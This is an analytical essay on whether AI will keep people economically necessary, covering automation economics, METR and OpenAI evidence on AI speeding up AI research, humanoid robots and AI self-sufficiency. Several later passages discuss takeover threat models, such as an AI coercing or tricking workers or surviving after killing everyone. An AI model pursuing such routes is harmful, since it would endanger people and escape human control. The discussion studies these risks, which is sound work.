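Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on the history of technology than on formulas. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote later that year, explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They accept that AI will transform the economy, but over decades, because each step after the invention of a new AI method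 takes longer. Companies have to turn the method into products, workers have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around the result.

Factory owners who bought electric generators saved little at first, because they only replaced the steam engine and left everything else where it was. The large gains came nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, once owners had laid out their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, partly because much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads.

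Meanwhile, they expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and checking that it does. They write that even if AI could one day do every task people do now, "this does not mean that human labor will be superfluous", because people will have moved to other tasks. Narayanan developed this argument in a July 2026 talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone understands well enough to take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even if AI did it instantly, an engineer would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast. He compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, and to the crews who steer ships now that engines have replaced rowers.

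Organisations change slowly, which is good reason to think the economy will need most people for another decade or two, but doesn't show that it always will. Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and Narayanan himself says his framework applies "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. The comparison with electricity may also overstate the delay. Unlike a generator, AI as able as a decent office manager could help to reorganise the workplace that uses it, and a new company can build itself around AI from the start. Even so, a twenty-year delay would give people more time to secure lasting legal and political protections.

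The ship example also supports a weaker conclusion than Narayanan wants. The largest container ships carry over 20,000 containers with a crew of about 25. If one person can oversee forty AI agents that each do a former colleague's job, forty jobs become one unless the amount of work grows enormously. Narayanan expects it to grow. He says software employment rose roughly 10,000-fold as better tools made programmers more productive. But at that time only programmers could do the extra work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that people moved to brain work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what they would move to once machines can do brain work too.

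Supervision is also mental work, and theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason why AI could not learn to manage other AIs, since a developer can pay people to record themselves doing any job and train a model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they concede that if a person must approve every decision, either that person will end up approving them without scrutiny or the company will lose out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which need far fewer people, and they include AI systems that oversee other AI systems among the promising methods.

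They also expect people to work at the boundaries between AI systems, passing the output of one to the next. But companies have a reason to remove people from those boundaries. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can profit from letting AI handle several consecutive steps, even if a person would be the better choice for one of those steps on its own. Suppose an AI drafts a contract, a lawyer adjusts one clause, and the AI then files it. If the lawyer needs twenty minutes to read the draft before making a two-minute change, the company may prefer to let the AI make the change, even if the result is slightly worse.

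Narayanan's best answer is that AI is not yet reliable enough for this. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks without checking its work. If it instead fails at random three times in ten on every kind of task, somebody has to check everything it does. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Companies that automate anyway risk losing data and paying for the damage, so he expects the market to keep people in control.

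Cost may preserve some of this work even after the technology improves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studies when full automation is worth paying for, using computer vision as its example. It concludes that partial automation is often the rational choice even in the long run. A company could let AI handle the routine cases and keep a few people for the hard ones. The number of people needed would depend on how common hard cases are and how quickly AI gets cheaper.

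If AI stayed at the average human level, experts could still supervise it, but average workers would have no obvious advantage over the AI they were checking. Adapting to AI is also hard work. Narayanan, a professor of computer science, says he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working with AI.

His more recent writing treats the future of work partly as a choice. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, want developers to build AI that shows its intermediate steps and responds quickly enough for people to work alongside it. They think attempts to automate all labour are unpromising technically and economically. But they acknowledge that they are in the minority and that Silicon Valley mostly aims at automation, so their essay is stronger evidence that a different future is possible than that it will happen.

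### Work that customers or the law want from a person

Chess computers have beaten the world champion since 1997, and people still pay to watch human grandmasters. In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make the same point about sport, where spectators value the struggle and achievement of a human athlete. No improvement in AI would remove this kind of demand, since it doesn't depend on people being better at the job. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport and running a kindergarten as examples of work that people may keep for decades.

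But most such work is not a bottleneck for anything else. A steelworks doesn't need singers or babysitters, so Binder's machine economy could keep growing without them. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point with a model in which an economy grows without limit even though AI can do only some of its tasks. People in jobs like singing and babysitting would have an income as long as customers wanted them, but they couldn't halt the economy by going on strike.

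Satisfying a preference for human workers also costs money. Many passengers presumably liked having an elevator operator to talk to, but building owners replaced operators with buttons. Chess probably supports no more than a few hundred full-time players. Care and teaching could employ far more people, since cutting classes from 25 children to five would take five times as many teachers. Thompson and colleagues also note that people spend more on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If people kept enough income to pay for it, personal service might employ a large part of the workforce. But if most people had lost their wages, the money would have to come from the state or a small number of rich customers, and the jobs would depend on their goodwill.

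Other jobs may survive because the law requires, or customers want, a person who can be held responsible. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* points out that reading a scan is only one of a radiologist's tasks. The radiologist also checks the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, explains the result and signs the report. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect growth, mentions lawyers and judges as occupations that regulation could reserve for people, but the model does not yet include such restrictions.

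Very few people could meet a requirement for human signatures. A hospital could ask one radiologist to sign for the work that ten used to do, and a company can accept legal liability and buy insurance without naming any individual. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon which found that giving people enough incentive to check AI's work properly becomes prohibitively expensive as AI gets more reliable. If an AI makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions and a clerk reviews 200 a day, the clerk will see a mistake about once every fifty working days, so an employer can't easily tell a clerk who reads everything from one who reads nothing.

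A legislature could still require human judges, doctors and police officers whatever the cost, but such rules would protect only a minority of jobs.

### Who would buy the goods

A popular objection to mass automation is that companies need customers. If nobody earns a wage, nobody can buy what the machines produce, so employers would, for their own sake, have to stop automating.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of this, employers would not stop. Suppose ten equal firms share a market. A worker costs 100 and an AI that does the same job costs 70, so replacing one worker saves 30. The worker used to spend half their pay on the firms' products, and a new job or benefits replace only 30% of the lost pay. The ten firms together lose sales of 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. But the firm that replaced the worker bears only a tenth of that, 3.5, and comes out 26.5 ahead. If every firm does the same,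 each saves 30 and loses 35 for every job it automates, so they all end up poorer.

Foreseeing the problem doesn't help, because each firm does better by automating, regardless of what its rivals do. Firms would break a voluntary agreement for the same reason. More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. In the model, a basic income helps people but doesn't change the incentive to automate. Only a tax on automation, equal to the loss each firm ignores, corrects that incentive. The result depends on owners spending less of their income on these products than workers do, which is realistic for groceries and family cars. Real firms might also automate more slowly once their sales fell and they had less money to invest.

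Even if companies needed millions of ordinary customers, they wouldn't need those customers to work. A government could tax the owners of the machines and give the money to households, which could then buy as much as before.

Companies could also sell mansions and rockets to owners and weapons to governments, and companies run by AI could buy chips, power stations and mining equipment from one another. Binder expects a fast-growing automated economy to produce mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories. He thinks the countries and companies that controlled the machines would reinvest most of the output to keep up with their rivals. Supermarkets would shrink in such an economy, but companies that sold excavators to automated mines would have plenty of customers.

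## Whether AI would stay at the average human level

Binder expects machines to take over the last human tasks within years, which assumes that AI would keep improving once it could do all the others. Many people who fear human-level AI also assume this, and mostly fear what would come after it. They have two reasons to doubt that AI would stay average. First, software with average skill gets cheaper every year and can work in ways no employee can, so it would not stay comparable to an average worker even if it never learned anything new. Second, AI might speed up the research that improves AI.

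### Average skill at a falling price

Suppose an AI bookkeeper does the job as well as a human one and costs the same, $30 an hour. Many companies wouldn't bother to switch. But Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If bookkeeping followed that trend, the AI would cost about $2.30 an hour after one year and $0.18 after two. The $60,000 that pays a person for 2,000 hours would then buy about 338,000 hours of AI work, even if the AI got no better at bookkeeping.

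The AI can also work 168 hours a week, compared with an employee's 40. An accounting firm could run 500 copies of it in the last week before a tax deadline and none the week after, which human staff would not accept.

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another in which they fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a second. Even if prices fell only 3.23-fold a year, the AI bookkeeper would cost $2.88 an hour after two years. The exact rate therefore matters less than whether benchmark prices are a good guide to the price of a whole job.

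Price declines measured on benchmarks may not carry over to real work. A benchmark question is usually short and has a known answer, so nobody has to check the result. Suppose that an hour of AI bookkeeping costs $30 at first and needs six minutes of checking by an accountant who costs $50 an hour. The checking adds $5, so as the AI gets cheaper, the total falls from $35 to about $7.30 in the first year, and then only to about $5.20 in the second. After that, cheaper AI makes almost no difference unless it also needs less checking. Cheaper AI also doesn't reduce the cost of its mistakes, such as losing a client.

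Developers also compete on benchmarks, and a small, cheap model may match a large one on a popular test but do worse with a client who has messy records. The estimates also measure the price of reaching a fixed score, but users often spend their savings on more or better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth over $7,000. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

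So a 13-fold fall is too optimistic for most whole jobs, at least while people still have to check the work. But human-level AI could undercut an average worker even if costs fell much more slowly. If the full cost, including checking and mistakes, halved each year, the bookkeeper's $30 would be under $4 after three years.

### The research feedback loop

AI could also become more capable. Human researchers are already improving it, and they have no reason to stop at the median person's ability, which is not a natural limit for a machine. More worryingly, better AI could do more of the research and produce still better AI, which would repeat the cycle.

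The loop sustains itself only if each gain in ability leads to enough extra research to produce another gain at least as large. Let *r* be the ratio of each gain to the one before. If *r* is 0.5, an initial gain of 10 points on some scale of ability leads to another 5, then 2.5, and the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If *r* is 1, the gains continue at 10 points each. If *r* is 1.2, the tenth gain is about 52 points. Progress speeds up as long as *r* stays above 1 and each round takes no longer than the last.

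In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop in which AI improves AI into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour. That labour adds to the total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments. Greater effort produces more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any step, and Davidson mainly asks whether it would speed up even with a fixed supply of chips.

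Experiments are one limit. Researchers have to test their ideas, and each test uses chips that a rival idea could have used. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, total effort might be proportional to

√(labour × compute).

Doubling the labour on the same chips then increases the effort by only 41%. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers could not find them by running more small experiments. Improvements also take more work over time, because researchers try the easiest ones first. As AI takes over some research tasks, the remaining human tasks take up a larger share of the time.

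Average people do not do AI research, so average ability alone would not start the loop. But AI's abilities are uneven, and programming is one of its strongest. The loop might therefore begin before AI matched the average person at most jobs. The developers' records suggest that the first two steps are already under way.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's research staff now use AI agents all day. OpenAI reported that in August 2026 the agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Fewer people came to the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them to concentrate on other improvements.

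OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often the agents succeed. In October, working without human help, they finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The rates also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

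These are large gains for seven months, but a success rate doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. OpenAI estimated how long the tasks would take a person, and the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, probably favouring ones they expected to work. Longer projects are much harder for the agents to finish unaided. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would complete it about 2% of the time.

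In the six months to July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. The agents resemble very productive junior staff. OpenAI describes its system as a "research intern" and is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

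### A doubling at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

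The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

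Readers cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. Most tasks in the benchmarks have clear answers, so faster progress on them might not mean faster progress at running a department or handling a difficult client. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

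Doubling the rate of progress would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total rate to double. Under the square-root formula, that takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

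Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve times. Such reports should be treated with caution, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on the speed-up she starts from. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead of 1.9. The same calculation, with methods and compute contributing equally, would then give only about three times the labour, before allowing for diminishing returns.

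The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the explanation of the 2024 speedup, since it dates a 90% acceleration across the industry to April of that year, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it.

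This explanation fits the public scores well. But METR, which saw private evidence, attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. That counts against the explanation, though outsiders can't judge how strongly. Both explanations can be partly right, since METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Even if AI caused the whole doubling, *r* might be below 1. If the loop were self-sustaining, progress should keep accelerating, but nostalgebraist sees one jump in Anthropic's scores, followed by a roughly straight line. By Cotra's reasoning, though, even a steady doubled rate would require more and more help from AI as improvements became harder to find, so a straight line is weak evidence in either direction. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. After reading METR's findings, Davidson moved towards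 expecting a self-sustaining loop, but he thinks it "could still go either way" because a shortage of compute might cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met if the company observes or expects AI to make progress twice as fast. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold for faster progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

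### The jump in pretraining

Separate figures come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

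The cause is not clear from the data. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model from around the time of the jump as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, so the next few models will be a good test.

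Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code by trial and reward. A model could therefore predict text much better without becoming a much better worker. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet* (2026) that METR noted in December that two broader indices of ability showed no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use the extra text they generate while working.

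### Stopping on purpose

Developers could also decide to hold AI at some level. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each company set limits on loss and other measures and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough.

OpenAI's experience suggests that if a limit covered only some models, researchers would shift their work to others. After security restrictions on its Astra models in August 2026, the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A limit would also have to cover many developers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a home computer trailed the leading systems by a year or less, so limiting two or three companies would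 not hold back the rest for long.

### Which routes need better AI

A takeover depends most on AI becoming more capable. If each copy needed 13 times less compute every year, the chips that can run 36 million copies today could run about 6 billion in two years. But those copies would still lack specialist expertise, which they would need to take over unless people had already handed them weapons and infrastructure. If AI systems doing AI research kept producing better AI systems, AI could gain that expertise, and people might have only months to notice and respond.

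AI would need much less skill to cause the gradual loss of influence, at least until the late stage, when officials and company founders also lose control. An AI with average skill that cost a tenth of the wage could replace many of Harwick's claims adjusters.

Governments and owners could stop depending on most of the population without any breakthrough in AI research. Software would need suitable machines to do physical work, but it would not have to be smarter than the people it replaced.

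Critics who expect the economy to keep needing people have the strongest case if AI stops improving, since some tasks would then remain beyond it for good. But many of those tasks would require above-average skill, so if AI stopped at the average level, surgeons and research scientists would be much better protected than the median worker.

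## Whether machines could build and maintain the economy without people

However capable it is, AI still runs on chips and electricity that people supply. If everyone died, most power stations would probably shut down within days or weeks, and the data centres would stop with them. People will have some leverage over AI and its owners until machines can do the physical work of making chips and generating electricity. Forecasts of when that will happen range from a few years to never.

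### Keeping the machines running

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra called AI self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself after all humans had died. Her definition covers the chips, factories, robots and power stations as well as the software. She prefers this milestone to AGI, a term that people can stretch to include existing chatbots.

Repair would be the most urgent job. Suppose a bearing wears out in a cooling pump at a power station. A machine would have to detect the fault, stop the pump, unbolt the casing and fit a new bearing. Spare parts would last for a while, but eventually machines would have to make bearings. That takes steel, and making steel takes iron mines, furnaces and trucks, which need bearings too.

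To grow, the AI population would also have to make chips. Cotra's example starts with mining very pure quartz. Machines would turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography equipment, and build both the buildings to house the finished chips and new power stations to run them. Globaia's *AI Chain*, a map of the physical supply chain behind AI, shows 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Machines could do without restaurants and cinemas, but if they couldn't carry out any one of the essential stages, the rest would eventually stop.

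Cotra says an AI would have to be self-sufficient to survive killing everyone. However, it wouldn't need a complete supply chain on the day it attacked. With enough robots, spare parts and chips, it might survive for years while it built the rest. It could also trick or coerce people into building what it lacked. But it would still need a great deal in place beforehand, and people would notice robots running mines and power stations all over the world, although they might see this as progress.

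Even if AI could run the whole chain, it would not be self-sufficient while people still ran the power stations. Cotra expects companies to hand over the work because machines would do it faster and more cheaply. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once machines were able to take over. A government could require human crews at a few essential stages, but its economy would grow more slowly than that of a rival without such a rule.

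### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three thresholds on the way to full automation. A chip factory can illustrate them. People and AI together make 100 chips a day there, but if the people left today, it would make none. The factory reaches adequacy once AI alone can make a few chips, however slowly. It reaches parity once losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy once output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a computer now plays better without a human partner.

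Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, by which she means the whole chain from mines to power stations. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and could reach parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. AI systems would become self-sufficient at about the time AI production reached adequacy. She expects every country to depend on fully automated armed forces by the time AI production reaches supremacy, so AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

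Her forecast for production depends on earlier progress in research. She expects automated research to create AI that needs far less data to learn a new skill, so it could quickly pick up mining or electrical engineering. Such AI would be well above the average human level. An average adult can learn to replace a bearing in a few weeks but might never master a lithography machine. If AI stayed at the average level, self-sufficiency would presumably take much longer than she predicts.

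### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen. They explained their reasons in a June 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

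Lee argues mostly from his experience reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that reliability, human maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. He expects humanoid robots to spread even more slowly. He thinks it would take ten to twenty years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

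Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by their software, as she believes self-driving cars were. Manufacturers are already producing the robots in quantity, so if she is right, better software could make them useful quite suddenly. Her ten-year forecast also assumes that AI will become much more intelligent in general, and that companies will automate physical work and office work at the same time.

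### Humanoid robots in 2026

Counts of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives 19,100 from one research firm and more than 22,000 from another. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives nearly 25,000 from a third. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim of over 40,000 from China alone. By every count, China makes nearly all of them. The total is still small compared with the robots already working in industry. Mulgan's *Robots are questions as well as answers* (2026) puts those at four million or more, most of them arms bolted to a factory floor.

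Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoid robots for the third quarter, up 347% on a year earlier and equivalent to 66,000 a year. If production doubled every year, manufacturers would have built 100 million robots in a little under eleven years. If it kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, it would take them about six. Lee accepts that production becomes fairly predictable once it takes off, but he doesn't think the robots on sale today are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

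Prices vary with size and purpose. Binder mentions a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree at about $13,500, and Tesla's reported target of $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Chinese manufacturers generally charge several hundred thousand yuan, according to Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, a report on the short working lives of humanoid robots for the business news service Yicai. (A hundred thousand yuan is about $14,000.) Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer that listed its shares in November, has made its robots run longer between charges, but Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, considers their relatively high cost a hurdle to widespread use. Batteries last between 90 minutes and five hours, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026)

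Videos of robots reveal little about an ordinary day's work, because a company can film a hundred attempts and publish the one that succeeds. *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a more informative test, in which the Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT put six humanoid robots on a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store in November. Four of them finished it. One couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop. Another couldn't stock shelves. Together they handled 1,730 tasks, or one every three to five minutes for each robot. That is slow for a shop assistant, though a few years earlier no robot could have done the job.

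### Whether the hands or the brains are the problem

A human hand has about two dozen independent movements and roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands now have more movements than that, but according to Newman's *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), none matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A few companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, but the sensors don't stand up to heavy use. Lee thinks handling objects is much harder for a robot than dancing, because picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

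The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a related argument. As the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, summarised it, engineers lack sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so they have no data for teaching a robot the skill. Others reply that robots could use different senses. Self-driving cars make up for their poorer vision with radar and lasers, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

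Having a person control a robot's body helps to separate the limits of its hardware from the limits of its intelligence. Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, so a good brain can evidently do a lot with a poor hand. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* also attributes the shortage of general-purpose robots to a lack of physical intuition rather than hardware.

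This supports Cotra on many tasks but probably not on all of them. A welder with a hook can see the joint, but a technician who reaches behind a panel to reconnect a cable has to work entirely by touch. Self-sufficient AI would have to do both jobs, or redesign the equipment so that nobody had to reach behind the panel. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers had redesigned the world's machines to be easier to handle, with bigger knobs for example.

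### Robots that wear out

Good evidence supports Lee's concern about durability. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, and Lee thinks a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would never pay for itself. Peng interviewed a manager whose company had bought robot hands from a leading Chinese supplier. Some broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about fifty times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said its hands had survived up to a million cycles in load tests.

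Dong Qinpeng, who runs robot development at the warehouse automation company Geek+, gave Peng a more typical figure. He said that a warehouse robot grasps something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day and that the leading hands last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, so a hand would wear out in one to two months. Simple two-fingered grippers last much longer but can't pick up everything in a large warehouse, so Geek+ settled on three fingers.

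In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. The arithmetic is right, but no current humanoid works continuously at human speed. A robot that was half as fast as a person and spent half its time charging or under repair would take about 24 weeks, which would still make it an excellent investment. Even if the robot needed a new $7,000 pair of hands every month, they would cost only about a third of the $21,600 that a month of continuous work is worth in Binder's example.

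Stopping a production line to replace a robot's broken hand costs more than the new hand, so the price of spare parts is not the main obstacle. At present, a person has to make the repair. Robots that broke down every month could still be very profitable for a company with human technicians, but a self-sufficient robot population would need robots that could reliably repair one another.

### What chip workers know

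Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and similar knowledge exists throughout the economy.

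Cotra answers that companies would have trained AI on this work beforehand, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra also argues that if AI became intelligent enough, it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable it would be to run a chip factory without staff. The factory would save thousands of salaries but might not run much faster, since he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work and people stay to fix them. Collier and Cotra replied that the real gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't easily supply as many as AI companies want, and attempts to make chips in America have run short of trained workers. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable but wondered whether they are short of workers in general or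 of expertise that is hard to pass on.

In Lee's thought experiment everyone vanishes without warning, which is harsher than what is likely to happen. AI would probably work beside the experts for years before people were gone, and a company could copy whatever one AI learned to all the others. The AI would have to be able to learn a job over months, which was still a weakness at the start of 2026. Obscure suppliers may be a harder problem than TSMC because, as Collier pointed out, a firm that makes one special valve has much less reason to pay for custom training. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn such jobs at about the same time through broad training, as language models did with programming, conversation and essay writing.

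### How many people AI would still need

AI could get quite close to self-sufficiency without good robots if it had people to direct. Cotra describes an AI population that depends on a thousand unskilled workers who wear head cameras and get instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

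He also thinks it would take far more than a thousand people. Some jobs are in awkward places, like telephone poles and crawl spaces, that are far apart. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee didn't know whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions. Cotra thinks machines could plausibly fill millions of physical jobs and leave only thousands for people.

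She guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a typical physical job and hire someone for the rest. If the work now takes 30 million people, that would leave between 300,000 and 1.5 million. To get down to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of the work. Reaching that level could take much longer if the last few tasks are the hardest to automate.

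A takeover would be much harder if the AI still needed several hundred thousand workers in many countries. They could bring it to a halt by refusing to work, and it would be difficult to threaten or bribe them all without anyone finding out. A few thousand would be much easier to control, and some might help willingly. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain and track the shrinking number of people it needs. Lee would watch whether humanoid robots begin to fill whole jobs, which would lead him to expect self-sufficiency much sooner. If factories instead keep buying specialised machines and hiring people to carry parts between them, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role.

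### How fast a machine economy could grow

Binder asks how fast the economy would grow if machines could do all the work. He assumes that AI can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost and that there is no other new technology. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the ore and electricity used to make aluminium.

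The calculation has five steps:

1. Take from the tables how much of every product each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of output.
2. Add the machines and buildings that each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computing.
4. Assume that nobody consumes anything, so that all output goes back into production.
5. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together without any of them running short.

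In symbols, let *x* be the list of what every industry produces in a year. Then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*,

where *A* gives the materials used up, *D* the replacements for worn-out equipment, *K* the stock of machines and buildings needed, and *g* the growth rate. The answer is the growth rate at which all the industries can expand in step.

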